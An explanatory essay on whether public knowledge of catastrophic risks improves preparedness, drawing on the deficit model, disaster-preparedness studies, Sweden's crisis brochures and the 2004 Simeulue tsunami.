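# Public knowledge of catastrophic risks: whether it improves preparedness, and what it competes with

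## What public knowledge of a catastrophic risk is, and what it could change

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would do serious harm to people on a national or global scale. Common examples are pandemics, nuclear war, very large volcanic eruptions, extreme climate change and the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists and campaigners have warned the public about such dangers since at least the 1940s, usually in the hope that knowing more would make people safer. Researchers disagree about how often it does, and about whether attention to rare, enormous dangers draws effort away from problems that are already hurting people.

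The term "catastrophic risk" has no sharp boundary. It clearly covers the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population, and excludes a flood in one small town, but many cases in between are unclear. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished such risks from "endurable" ones, from which humanity could eventually recover. His examples of endurable risks include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, and he did not mean that anyone should find them acceptable. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he added that on many theories of value even a small reduction in existential risk is enormously valuable, because the whole future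 of humanity depends on it.

Philosophers still disagree about exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks, for instance, whether to judge a catastrophe by how things turn out or by how the prospects looked beforehand. For public knowledge, the practical difference is that people have lived through other catastrophes and learned from them, but nobody has lived through an existential one.

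### Prevention, preparedness and response

Prevention makes a catastrophe such as a pandemic less likely to start, as when a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses tightens its safety rules. Preparedness is what people do beforehand to limit the harm if it starts anyway, such as a health ministry stocking masks or a household keeping a few weeks of medicine. Response is what people do once it has started, such as testing, isolating the sick and handing out the masks.

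The United Nations defines preparedness a little differently. In the vocabulary that an expert working group recommended in 2016, it means the "knowledge and capacities" to anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. By that definition, people who have learned about a risk are already better prepared, even if they have stored no supplies. Whether learning leads people to take such measures is in dispute, so it is clearer to keep the word for the measures themselves. "Mitigation" is also ambiguous, because in disaster work it means lessening the damage from an event, while in climate policy it means cutting the emissions that cause the problem.

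### Four meanings of awareness

Campaigners often say they want to raise awareness, a word that covers at least four things. A person may have heard of a risk. They may understand it, meaning they know roughly how the harm would happen and what anyone could do. They may worry about it. And they may attend to it, meaning they notice news about it, talk about it and give it time.

Understanding a catastrophic risk, worrying about it and paying attention to it are different things. Suppose a retired missile engineer can explain how a warhead reaches its target and what fallout does to a city downwind, but she isn't worried and has barely thought about the subject in ten years. Her grandson can't name the countries that have nuclear weapons, but he lies awake worrying because he saw a film about them. Their neighbor, a newspaper editor, reads about arsenals every working day without dread and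 has only a hazy grasp of the physics. All three would tell a pollster that they were "aware of the risk of nuclear war", and their answers would not show how they differ.

The political scientist Jon Miller drew part of this distinction in a 1983 article, which Nerlich (2017) quotes in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*. Miller warned against assuming that people who pay no attention to science policy are ignorant. Everyone ignores a vast number of issues, and many who ignore science policy are well educated and busy with some other cause.

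Risk perception is a person's own judgement of how likely and how bad a danger is. It is related to both understanding and worry but distinct from them. The engineer may think nuclear war is more likely than her grandson does and still worry about it less. These distinctions also matter for the claim that talk of existential risk crowds out concern for present harms, because a limit on how much people can worry would be different from a limit on how much they can attend to.

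### From knowledge to protection

Public knowledge could reduce the harm from a catastrophe in several ways. Households that know about a danger may prepare for it. During the event, people who already know what to do may act faster, or at least recognise sensible instructions. Voters and campaigners may press a government to prevent the event or prepare for it. A few people may change what they work on or where they donate, as when a biologist moves into vaccine research.

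The Royal Society (2026), Britain's national academy of science, describes two of these routes when it says that being able to engage with science gives people the power to make informed choices about how to live and to influence how society uses science. It lists pandemics and uncontrolled artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) among today's central concerns.

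Each route has several steps and can fail at any of them. The United Nations describes an early warning system as four connected parts: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting of the hazard, communication of the warning, and preparedness to act on it. If one part fails, the whole system can fail. Even a perfect cyclone forecast doesn't help a village that has no radio to receive it, and it helps little if the village has no shelter.

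For a household the links run something like this:

- The warning reaches the people in it, from a source they trust.
- They conclude that the danger concerns them.
- They see something they could do, and believe both that they can manage it (self-efficacy) and that it would protect them if they did (outcome efficacy).
- They actually do it.
- The measure works on the day.

In a hypothetical case where each of the five links stops three in ten of the households that reach it, about 17 per cent of households end up better protected (0.7 multiplied by itself five times). An information campaign that got every household past the first link would raise that share only to 24 per cent. Real links are not equally strong, and the campaign would achieve more if it also told people what to do. But where nearly everyone has already heard of a danger, as with nuclear war, telling them again that it exists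 can't add much.

The political route can work without most people doing anything. A small, persistent group may be enough to get a ministry to act, and a building code protects tenants who have never heard of the fault line under their street. But this route takes more steps. Concern has to reach officials, compete with every other demand on them, and lead to a law or funding. The funding then has to buy something that still works years later when the event arrives. A handful of people may account for most of the effect of the route through work and giving, and a survey of the general population would probably miss them.

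How public knowledge can help depends on the danger. Knowing about earthquake risk can lead people to prepare their homes, press governments and companies to act, or choose to work on the problem. Household supplies would not protect people from human extinction, so public knowledge of that risk would have to help almost entirely through pressure on governments and companies or through people's choice of work. Evidence that households ignore leaflets is therefore discouraging for earthquake safety but has little bearing on AI risk.

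### The deficit model

Much risk communication has assumed that people fail to act because they lack the facts, and that experts should therefore supply them. Critics call this the deficit model. According to Nerlich, the sociologist Brian Wynne coined the name in a draft paper for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988. Researchers who took up the criticism usually trace the outlook to Bodmer (1985), *The public understanding of science*, a Royal Society report that led to a great expansion of science communication in Britain.

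The report probably didn't deserve this. Nerlich reread it and found no clear endorsement of the deficit model, although a colleague later pointed her to a passage on the public's "deficiencies in knowledge and understanding". The report's authors wanted people to understand the methods and limits of science as well as its facts. They expected better understanding to improve public decisions, but said explicitly that this was not because people would then make the "right" ones. The label came from the model's opponents.

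The best-known case against the model comes from Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), which draws on interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident onto the hills there. Scientists at first said the effects would be negligible. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep for three weeks, then extended the ban indefinitely. The scientists had relied on observations of clay soils, which bind caesium, but in the acid peat of the hills it stayed mobile and passed through the grass back into the lambs. Farmers who followed official advice to keep their animals lost compensation as a result. When researchers fenced sheep into test plots, the farmers correctly warned that animals used to open hillside would lose condition and spoil the experiment.

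The farmers also lived beside the Sellafield nuclear complex, where the authorities had kept secret much about a 1957 reactor fire. They judged what scientists told them by the record of the institutions that had sent the scientists. Wynne concluded that whether people accept scientific advice depends largely on trust, which grows out of social relationships and identities.

This is strong evidence that distrust need not come from ignorance, but weaker evidence against supplying facts, because the experts' claims were wrong. A correct account of peat soils in June 1986 would have helped the farmers a great deal.

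Official opinion in Britain turned against the deficit model in 2000. According to the Royal Society, a House of Lords committee criticised the model that year and called for more dialogue between scientists and the public. The foreword to the Office of Science and Technology and the Wellcome Trust's *Science and the Public* (2000) described the model as less relevant than it had been. In the United States, the National Academies' *New Report Recommends Research Agenda for Effective Science Communication* (2016) said more bluntly that the model is wrong.

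The deficit model has persisted despite criticism. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, suggest that scientists' training leads them to expect lay audiences to process information rationally, and that their institutions help sustain this expectation. The model's critics may also think in terms of deficits. Bauer et al. (2007) describe three successive schools of research on science and the public, each of which starts by attributing a deficit to someone.

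A further objection is that people may not act on accurate information even when they trust it. The National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) points out that people may understand the science and take it into account but still act against it, because they have other things to consider. A family that knows about the fault line may stay for the job and the school. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the communicator meant to inform people or persuade them. The National Academies also concede that their starting assumption, that communicating science changes what people do, has some research support but needs more.

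The reaction against the deficit model can go too far. In *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think It Is* (2026), Besley and Yeo argue that the evidence shows only a weak relationship between textbook science knowledge, such as knowing that the Earth goes round the Sun, and favourable attitudes to science. It doesn't show what other kinds of information do. Besley and Yeo see substantial evidence that even one-way communication can change beliefs and feelings if it covers risks and benefits, what other people do, whether the audience can carry out the action, and why the source deserves trust. Such changes often go together with changes in behaviour.

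It seems more useful to distinguish knowledge of a hazard from knowledge of what to do about it. A lecture on how viruses mutate and a note on which medicines to keep at home both count as "information about pandemics", but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect. The distinction also helps explain the weak link between knowing about a hazard and preparing for it, since a test of hazard knowledge may not cover what to do.

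### What each kind of evidence can show

Suppose a city posts a booklet about pandemics to its residents and wants to know whether it did any good.

The cheapest method is to survey people and see whether those who know more have also stored more supplies. A correlation would have several possible explanations. Knowledge may have led people to store supplies, or people who had already decided to store them may have read up afterwards. People with money and a spare room may also do more of both. Surveying the same people over time can help show which came first, but it can't rule out a hidden cause.

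A randomised trial can test whether public information improves preparedness. A city randomly chooses which streets receive a booklet about pandemics, then sends someone to check household supplies six months later. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the booklet. The result applies only to that booklet in that city. It also covers only supplies, since the trial will almost certainly end before a pandemic shows whether they save anyone. A trial like this can't test how public alarm affects national governments, because nobody can randomly assign which governments face it.

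In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different messages and compare their answers to the same questions. This isolates the effect of the message on what people say. Researchers use the method for dangers such as nuclear war and AI, where there are no household supplies to inspect. But participants read the message because they were asked to, unlike most people who come across a news story, and they usually answer within minutes. People who support a policy on a questionnaire may not vote or write to a legislator about it, and the effect may be gone a week later.

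Sometimes an accident or an arbitrary rule determines who receives information about a risk. A hill blocks a television broadcast from one valley but not the next, or a school system introduces disaster lessons in a particular year. The great advantage of these natural experiments is that researchers can observe real behaviour over long periods, occasionally including a real disaster. The comparison is valid only if the groups were otherwise alike, which researchers can make plausible but can't guarantee.

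Historical cases are the only evidence that lets researchers trace the whole political chain, from a warning through public alarm to a treaty or a budget. Documents and memoirs may show that a leader had public opinion in mind, but not what the leader would have done without it, and several causes are usually at work at once. Historians also tend to pick the warnings that people remember. Unheeded warnings about disasters that never came leave little trace, so the famous cases probably make warnings look more powerful than they are.

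No existential catastrophe has happened, and if one did, there might be nobody left to study it. Anyone asking whether public knowledge would help therefore has to extrapolate from earthquakes, epidemics and narrow escapes. The extrapolation is modest for a pandemic somewhat worse than the one in 1918, but much larger for the loss of control over AI, where households have nothing to store and no earlier disaster can show which measures would have worked.

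## Whether knowing about a hazard makes households prepare

Most research on households and risk information concerns earthquakes, floods, storms and wildfires, which happen often enough to study. People who know more about one of these hazards prepare slightly more for it. Preparation is more strongly correlated with believing that a measure would work, feeling able to carry it out and seeing other people do it. It is less clear how much of this is cause and effect, because there are few experiments and some measured interest in preparing rather than actual preparation.

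### From threat to action

Protection motivation theory is a common explanation of why some people protect themselves from a danger while others put it out of their minds. The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed it in 1975 to explain the effects of frightening messages, and revised it in 1983. According to the theory, people first judge the threat and then judge whether they can cope with it.

Judging the threat means asking how bad the event would be and how likely it is to happen to oneself. In the revised theory people also count what they gain by carrying on as before, such as the money they don't spend on flood barriers. If the threat still seems small, they stop there. If it seems serious, they ask whether a protective measure would work (outcome efficacy, which Rogers called response efficacy), whether they could manage it (self-efficacy), and what it would cost them in money, time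 and trouble. Roughly:

- threat appraisal = severity + likelihood − the rewards of not acting
- coping appraisal = outcome efficacy + self-efficacy − the costs of acting

People don't calculate these sums explicitly, and the theory doesn't define units for them. A person's response depends on how the two results combine. Someone who finds the threat serious and thinks she can cope forms an intention to protect herself. If she finds it just as serious but sees no way to cope, she remains frightened, and the easiest way to feel better is to think about the danger differently. She may decide that it won't happen here, that the authorities will handle it, or that there is no point worrying about fate.

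Suppose a family in an earthquake zone learns that the tall bookcase beside a child's bed could fall and kill the child. A bracket is cheap and takes ten minutes to fit, so they fit one. Then they learn of a greater danger, that the building might collapse. Because they rent their flat and only the landlord can strengthen the walls, they may well decide that the earthquake probably isn't coming.

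If the theory is right, telling people more about a threat helps only if they can already see a way to cope, and may otherwise make things worse. Some field evidence supports this. *Wildfire imagery reduces risk information-seeking among homeowners as property wildfire risk increases* describes postcards with alarming pictures that made the homeowners at greatest risk less likely to seek information, even though the cards advertised a website on how to reduce that risk.

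The theory explains how people form intentions but not whether they act on them, and many intentions are never carried out. It also treats preparing as a private calculation, with no obvious place for what the neighbours are doing.

### Which beliefs go with preparing

*Meta-analyses of factors motivating climate change adaptation behaviour* (van Valkengoed and Steg, 2019) pooled 106 studies covering 64,511 people in 23 countries to find which beliefs and circumstances go along with adaptive behaviour, meaning what people do to protect themselves from hazards such as floods and hurricanes. It reported each link as a correlation, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that the factor statistically accounts for.

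| Factor | Correlation with adaptive behaviour | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | .14 | about 2% |
| Risk perception | .20 | 4% |
| Self-efficacy | .26 | about 7% |
| Outcome efficacy | .29 | about 8% |
| Seeing others act | .29 | about 8% |

The shares overlap because people who think a measure works also tend to think they can carry it out, so the shares can't simply be added together.

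The two per cent figure somewhat understates the importance of knowledge. Suppose half the households in a town know a lot about floods, half know little, and half of all households have prepared. A correlation of .14 would then mean that 57 per cent of the knowledgeable households had prepared, against 43 per cent of the others. A gap of that size would be well worth having if a city could produce it with a booklet. For outcome efficacy, the same calculation gives roughly 65 against 35 per cent.

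But a correlation can't show that the booklet would produce the gap, and reverse causation distorts these numbers in different ways. For example, a worried family straps down its water heater, stores some water, and then feels safer. A researcher who surveys the family the following year will count it as well prepared and not very worried. With enough families like this, a survey could find no correlation between worry and preparation even if worry had caused all of the preparation. Weinstein and Nicolich describe this problem in *Correct and incorrect interpretations of correlations between risk perceptions and risk behaviors* (1993). It helps explain why risk perception predicts people's intentions better than their past actions, since an intention hasn't yet made anyone safer. Another reason is that a worried person can sincerely intend to prepare without finding the money or time to do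 it.

Preparing probably raises people's confidence in the measures they take. Someone who has strapped down a water heater knows that she can do it, and would like to think it was worth doing. Preparing also lowers perceived risk, so the table may understate the effect of risk perception and overstate the effect of efficacy, and its ranking could partly be an artefact. *Psychological influences and implications for household disaster preparedness*, a systematic review of the psychology of preparing for natural disasters, still treats risk perception as a crucial factor, but notes that its different dimensions affect particular measures in diverse and complex ways.

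The figure for knowledge also depends on whether a study tested knowledge of the hazard or knowledge of what to do about it.

### Telling people what to do

In *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2012) argue that campaigns should concentrate on telling people what to do. Their evidence is a telephone survey of 3,300 households across the continental United States between April 2007 and February 2008. They asked whether people had made an emergency plan, stockpiled supplies, bought things to make themselves safer, or copied important documents. The average household had done 1.2 of these four things.

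They then tried to explain the differences between households by asking which of the four actions people had received information about, how many sources and channels it had come through, and which of the actions they knew someone else had taken. They also asked people to rate how much they knew about preparing for terrorism and how effective the four actions were. Finally, they asked about what sociologists call milling, which here means looking for more information and discussing it with others.

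Wood and colleagues analysed the answers with a path model. They assumed a causal order, from information through knowledge and beliefs to action, and estimated the strength of each link while holding the other factors constant. A coefficient of .33 means that a household one standard deviation higher on the first factor is, on average, a third of a standard deviation higher on the next. (A standard deviation measures how widely households differ.) An indirect effect is the product of the coefficients along its route. For instance, receiving information through more channels goes with greater knowledge (.27), which goes with more action (.14), so the indirect effect by that route is .27 × .14, or about .04. The totals below are the sums of these products over every route in the published model.

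| Factor | Direct link to preparing | Total, with indirect routes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing others who have prepared | .33 | .39 |
| Receiving information on what to do | .17 | .24 |
| Thinking the actions effective | .18 | .18 |
| Knowing what to do | .14 | .16 |
| Milling | .09 | .09 |
| Number of sources and channels | none | .06 |

The whole model accounts for 38 per cent of the variation in preparing, which is a lot for a survey of this kind. Wood and colleagues conclude that campaigns should describe the actions, how to take them and how each one cuts losses, and focus less on the science and scale of disasters. They also suggest aiming programmes at an unusual audience, people who have already prepared, and encouraging them to show their friends, because seeing other people prepare has the strongest link with preparing.

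The advice to describe actions fits the meta-analysis and is probably right, but the survey supports it less firmly than Wood and colleagues suggest. They didn't include risk perception in their model and list it as a subject for future research. They also asked only about information on what to do, so they couldn't compare it with information about the danger. Their case against talking about risk rests mainly on earlier work and on the reasonable idea that telling people what to do is quicker than hoping they will work it out.

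The link with other people's preparations could also have several explanations. People who have stockpiled food talk about it and find out who else has. Friends resemble each other, and people on the same hurricane coast have the same reasons to buy plywood. Some of the .33 must come from this, but a single survey can't show how much. The further recommendation to repeat the message for years over many channels has the least support, because the number of sources and channels has the smallest total in the table and the survey didn't measure how often people had heard the message.

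Still, the survey supports the distinction between knowing about a hazard and knowing what to do. Self-rated knowledge of what to do correlates with preparing at .35 before adjusting for other factors, compared with .14 for knowledge in the meta-analysis. Part of the difference may reflect confidence, because people who rate their knowledge highly are also reporting that they feel capable.

### What trials have found

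Random assignment would settle many of these doubts. *Social support, educational, and behavioral modification interventions for improving household disaster preparedness* (2024) reviews 17 studies, 12 of them randomised trials, with 6,149 participants in total. The programmes included classes, drills, counselling, video games and checklists, and some handed out supply kits. In one trial, the treatment group discussed disasters and practised what to do in four one-hour classes, while the comparison group received similar material by post. In another, parents in an emergency department waiting room received either a safety report tailored to their answers or a generic one.

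The pooled results are these:

- **Supplies.** Two randomised trials with 403 people gave an odds ratio of 6.12, meaning that the odds of having supplies were about six times higher in the treated groups. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 284, so the data fit anything from serious harm to a miracle. One trial had found no effect and the other a large one.
- **Knowledge.** Four randomised trials gave a difference of 0.96 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 2.08. This is a large estimate that could easily be nothing.
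- **Preparedness behaviour.** Six randomised trials with 1,343 people gave a difference of 0.53 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.91. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average treated person would score higher than about 70 per cent of the comparison group.

The reviewers call the behavioural effect small and rate the certainty of the evidence for all three results as very low. They judged nine of the twelve randomised trials to be at high risk of bias, often because participants knew they had taken the course and reported on their own behaviour. The finding of "no clear effect" on supplies therefore does not prove that programmes fail.

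Two of the reviewers' choices limit what their results imply about public information. They counted violence by a partner as a kind of disaster, reasoning that a woman planning to leave also needs an escape plan and a packed bag. Three of the six trials behind the behavioural result concern such violence, and findings from counselling people in immediate danger may not apply well to floods. The reviewers also treated mass media campaigns and posted leaflets as the comparison condition, so the review can show whether teaching and personal help add anything to a leaflet, but not whether a leaflet is better than nothing.

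Nobel and Hiscox (2025), in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, describe a much larger experiment, which assigned messages at random and recorded responses by computer. In December 2023, just before the Australian fire season, a large bank emailed 12,985 customers who owned homes in bushfire-prone parts of New South Wales. Everyone received the same advice: clear the gutters, keep the lawn short and remove things that burn easily. Half got a subject line and header that named their suburb, and the other half got generic ones.

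Of the 6,461 people whose subject line named their suburb, 62 (0.96 per cent) clicked the link to learn more, compared with 31 of the 6,524 others (0.48 per cent). Naming the suburb doubled the click rate, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, but it added only about one click for every 200 emails. Nobel and Hiscox had planned to use visits to the web page as a main outcome, but they relied on clicks because the bank's system failed to record some visits. The recorded visits showed the same pattern, with 19 from people whose subject line named their suburb and 4 from the others.

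Nobel and Hiscox acknowledge that they measured engagement with the email rather than protection, and argue that engagement usually comes first. Nobody checked whether households had cleaned their gutters. The email itself listed the three steps, so a reader could follow them without clicking and never appear in the data, while another could click, skim the page and do nothing. Both groups got the advice, in different wordings, so the experiment is good evidence that a bank should put the suburb in the subject line, but it doesn't show whether sending the advice made any home safer.

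### Sweden's brochures

A national campaign reaches far more people than a trial, but leaves researchers no unexposed group for comparison. Sweden sent households brochures about war several times between 1943 and 1987, then stopped when the Cold War ended. In 2018 the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency (MSB) resumed the mailings, sending *Om krisen eller kriget kommer* ("If crisis or war comes") to 4.8 million households. It described threats such as forest fires, storms, cyberattacks and military conflict nearby, and explained how to prepare for the failure of ordinary services.

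In a survey the agency commissioned the following January, 63 per cent of respondents said the brochure had made them think more about how they would manage in a crisis, but only 22 per cent had improved their preparedness at home after reading it (MSB, 2019). Those who had done nothing most often explained that they planned to do it later (34 per cent) or that they thought the risk of crisis or war was very small. In terms of protection motivation theory, people who gave the latter reason did not judge the threat serious enough to act on. Those who planned to prepare later had apparently judged that the threat was serious and that they could do something about it, but they still had not acted.

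Reflection may be a kind of mental preparedness, as the agency's director-general said, but households still need stored drinking water if the supply fails. The 22 per cent result is better than it is usually taken to be. If it held across the country, about a million households did something after a single mailing. It is unknown how many would have done so anyway, and large forest fires that July may have persuaded some of them.

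Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then gave Swedes a much stronger reason to prepare. Eriksson and Denk (2024), in *Medborgarengagemang i hemberedskap i kampanj- och kristider*, asked about 1,700 people in a 2023 national survey what they had done since the invasion. Seventy-three per cent had noticed news about home preparedness, and 68 per cent had thought about how they would get through a week without help. Sixty-two per cent had read the brochure, by then five years old, and 61 per cent had discussed the subject with people around them. Thirty-nine per cent had bought things to be better prepared, well above the 22 per cent of 2019, although the questions differed and the invasion came in between.

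Eriksson and Denk also arranged the answers as a staircase, on which people count at each step only if they have climbed all the earlier ones:

| Step | Share of respondents | Share of those on the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed news or thought about their preparedness | 81% | |
| Also looked for information or discussed it | 62% | 77% |
| Also read the brochure | 46% | 74% |
| Also bought things or took part in training | 29% | 63% |

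In this real example of the chain from warning to protection, the last step is the weakest. If the campaign had got everyone to take the first step, and the same proportion had continued at each later step, the share completing the chain would have risen from 29 to about 36 per cent. If everyone who got as far as reading the brochure had also acted, it would have risen to 46 per cent. Some people acted without completing the earlier steps. Since 39 per cent bought supplies and at most 29 per cent did so after all the earlier steps, at least one person in ten bought supplies after skipping a step, such as reading the brochure.

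Worry also rose faster than action after heavy media coverage in January 2024 of public statements that war could come to Sweden. MSB's *Undersökning om allmänhetens reaktioner efter skarpa krigsuttalanden* (2024) reports that 38 per cent of people felt more worried and that one in three had begun to think more about their own preparedness.

The agency sent out a new version of the brochure later that year, and this time it surveyed people first. By early 2025, 64 per cent had taken in the contents, according to MSB's *Undersökning visar* (2025). The share who knew where to find information on preparing had risen from 58 to 68 per cent, and the share who planned to improve their own preparedness had risen from 57 to 63 per cent. Thirty-nine per cent had felt worried when the brochure arrived, compared with 24 per cent in 2018, though the most common reaction was a sense of responsibility.

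So the brochure probably taught people something. The gain in plans is smaller, and the 2019 survey is a reason for caution about them. Forty-three per cent said they already had enough for at least a week, but the agency's summary gives no earlier figure for comparison. The respondents came from a web panel with too few people over 65 to report separately, which limits what the survey can show about who could manage alone for a week.

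Raising awareness of the general advice to prepare may now do little to increase preparedness. In neighbouring Denmark, a 2025 poll for DSK, a grocers' trade association, found that nearly 95 per cent of people already knew the authorities had recommendations on preparing for a crisis.

*Hemberedskap 2025* (Livsmedelsverket, 2025), a survey of 8,108 people for Sweden's national food agency, found that 61 per cent said they had food at home for a week or more, but only 36 per cent said they had enough to drink. Forty-eight per cent knew that the official advice was to keep a week's worth of both. At least 13 per cent therefore had a week's food without being able to state the advice, and the real number is surely higher, because many people keep a full freezer for reasons unrelated to war. Drink is probably a better sign of deliberate preparation, because hardly anyone stores a week's water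 by accident.

### Who responds least, and why

The people who respond least to the Swedish campaigns tend to be those with the fewest resources. In Eriksson and Denk's survey, 36 per cent of people with the most education reached the top of the staircase, compared with 15 per cent of those with the least. The figure was also 36 per cent for people with monthly incomes of 45,000 kronor or more, but 17 per cent for those below 15,000 kronor. Homeowners did better than tenants (31 against 23 per cent), and women better than men (33 against 24). People under 30 did far worse than the middle-aged. Where people lived made almost no difference, although earlier Swedish studies had found rural people better prepared.

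These comparisons take one characteristic at a time, so they can't show whether a student who is young, poor and renting is held back by her age, her lack of money or the fact that she rents. The links are also weak. Even education, which has the strongest, accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in how many of seven activities people had taken part in.

Trust also matters. Of those with very little confidence in public authorities, 40 per cent had done none of the seven things, or even noticed the news about preparedness, compared with 8 per cent of those with very great confidence. The Cumbrian farmers similarly distrusted official scientists. Eriksson and Denk found no statistical support for the popular picture of the "prepper" who fills a cellar because he expects nothing from the state. However, their staircase would partly miss such a man, because he can't reach the top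 without reading the government's brochure.

Lack of information is a poor explanation for why households don't prepare. Eriksson and Denk list several others from research on risk communication. People may accept the risk, think that protection is someone else's job, lack the means, have more urgent problems, or be tired of hearing about the risk. Thinking that protection is someone else's job can't be the main obstacle in Sweden, where 76 per cent of respondents to a food agency poll said they had a large responsibility for feeding their own household in a crisis.

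Lack of means is a more serious obstacle to preparing. At three litres per person per day, a family of four needs 84 litres of water for a week, which is easy to store in a house with a garage but hard to store in a two-room flat. The food agency's survey fits this. Tenants had the smallest stores of most kinds of food, while people in detached houses and on farms more often had enough drink for over two weeks. People in flats, rented or owned, were less likely to have a way of cooking without electricity. Tenants in flats were also more likely than others to say their preparedness had worsened over the past five years, while owners of houses more often said it had improved.

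Protection motivation theory treats money and housing as costs and as limits on self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can act, but they also limit what people can actually do. A tenant who thinks she can't strengthen her building is right, and so is a parent who thinks this month's wages won't cover a second week's groceries. A message designed to raise their confidence would have to mislead them, and more facts about the hazard would mostly worry them more.

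People over 65 are a partial exception to the pattern. They were less engaged with the campaigns than the middle-aged, but in the food agency's survey they were more likely to have food for over a week. This may be more because of habit than because of any brochure.

Programmes can give supplies directly to households that lack the means to prepare. Some programmes in the 2024 review handed out kits, and the review cites earlier work in which families of children with special needs stayed better prepared after receiving supplies. Advice to store a week's provisions would have been inappropriate in two of the studies, which took place in communities still recovering from a disaster. Most participants there had moved into temporary structures, and about a third had recently struggled to get food and water.

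Swedish policy partly allows for such differences. It asks people who can manage alone for a week to do so, leaving public help to go first to those who need it most. A brochure that mainly persuades comfortable homeowners to prepare therefore still does some good, because fewer households need help in a crisis. This works only if the authorities have enough food and water for everyone else.

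## How knowledge is used once a disaster begins

Stored water and a household plan mostly help people through the days after a disaster. In the first minutes, survival can depend on how fast people recognise the danger and whether they already know what to do. Most people spend some of that time checking whether the danger is real. Knowledge they picked up years earlier can shorten this delay, and it probably saved many lives in two well-studied tsunamis. In one of the places they struck, a mistaken belief about where to go contributed to well over a hundred deaths.

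### From warning to action

The Protective Action Decision Model is a standard account of how people respond to an approaching disaster. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes a revised version that draws on research into floods, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions and chemical accidents.

People start to use what they know about a hazard when they see or hear it, notice neighbours packing their cars, or get a message from the authorities. A tornado's funnel cloud and roar are hard to mistake. The sea drawing back before a tsunami is more ambiguous, and people cannot sense radiation.

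To use information during a disaster, people have to receive it, pay attention to it and understand it. When a tornado threatened Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast warnings, but the residents routinely listened to Spanish-language stations. Even people who receive a warning may understand very little of it if it is full of technical terms like "millirem".

Someone who has understood a warning still has to believe it, and people tend to see their surroundings as normal for as long as they can. If they believe the warning, they ask whether they are personally in danger. Next they work out what to do from memory, official advice or watching others, and settle on a plan. Even a minimal evacuation plan needs a destination, a route and a means of transport. Finally they ask whether they have to act now. Many people who receive hurricane warnings wait until the last minute,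 when bad weather and traffic slow everyone down.

At any stage, a person who can't answer the question looks for more information, usually from the news or from people they know. Lindell and Perry warn that people can keep doing this until it is too late to escape. Few people go through every step in order, though, and a highly trusted official may get people to leave at once without explaining why.

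Prior knowledge can save time at almost every stage. Suppose an earthquake shakes a seaside town for two minutes. A visitor sweeps up broken dishes and tries to phone her husband. A resident who learned as a child that long shaking can mean a tsunami already knows that the threat is real, that it concerns anyone near the beach, and that she should climb the hill behind the school. Her knowledge won't help if she can't walk, and it may not be enough if her children are somewhere else, because families in sudden disasters rarely evacuate until they have found one another or agreed where to meet.

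Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Evolutionary Characteristics and Influencing Factors of Public Response Behaviors*, found the same demand for information in 8,365 comments about Typhoon Ragasa on the Chinese video platform Douyin. Before the storm arrived in 2025, people mostly sought and shared news of it. Comments that expressed a stronger sense of risk were more likely to be about information, but no more likely to be about protective action. Comments are a poor measure of action, however, because people who are busy protecting their homes may not post.

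Delaying evacuation can be fatal. *Tsunami evacuation* (Fraser, Leonard and colleagues, 2012) cites figures from the March 2011 tsunami in Rikuzentakata, Japan. One of the 33 people who left immediately died (3 per cent), compared with 42 of the 147 who didn't (29 per cent). Some of those who stayed were probably too old or ill to leave quickly, so the decision to wait probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

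### Simeulue, 2004

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra set off a tsunami that killed about 130,000 people in the Indonesian province of Aceh. Simeulue, an island in Aceh, was close enough to the epicentre for the first waves to arrive within 10 to 20 minutes. The tsunami killed seven of the island's 78,128 people, about one in 11,000, according to *Smong* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006). Some sources give 44 deaths, but *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* (2026), an ethnographic study of the island, notes that this count may include victims of a second earthquake three months later.

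In 1907 a tsunami killed a large part of the island's population, as much as 70 per cent according to the legend. Survivors told their children and grandchildren about the *smong*, a local word for the ocean coming onto the land, and taught them to run to the hills after strong shaking that lasts about a minute. Families passed this on in bedtime stories and songs. Every survivor of the later tsunami whom McAdoo and colleagues interviewed on the island knew the story.

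In Langi, a village of about 800 people on the north coast, the wave arrived eight minutes after the shaking ended. The water came ashore 10 to 15 metres above sea level and left only the concrete foundations of the houses, but nobody died. At Jantang, on the mainland, the first wave took 20 minutes to arrive, yet by some reports well over half of about 10,000 people died. McAdoo and colleagues spoke to four survivors there, none of whom had known about tsunamis or connected the shaking with any further danger. *The Human Impact of Tsunamis*, a review of research on tsunami deaths, gives a similarly high death rate of 70 per cent for the Acehnese town of Calang.

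The wave's travel time can't explain the difference, since it reached Langi in less than half the time it took to reach Jantang. Terrain explains part of it, because most people on Simeulue could reach a ridge within a couple of kilometres. The same story would have saved far fewer of them on a wide coastal plain. Jantang had hills too, but separatist guerrillas lived in them. Survivors said the approaching wave sounded like gunfire, and people there had learned to stay indoors when they heard shooting, so their prior knowledge was of a different danger. The water also reached higher than at Langi. McAdoo and colleagues photographed a refrigerator stranded 19 metres above sea level at Jantang, although they think a quick response would still have saved a great many people.

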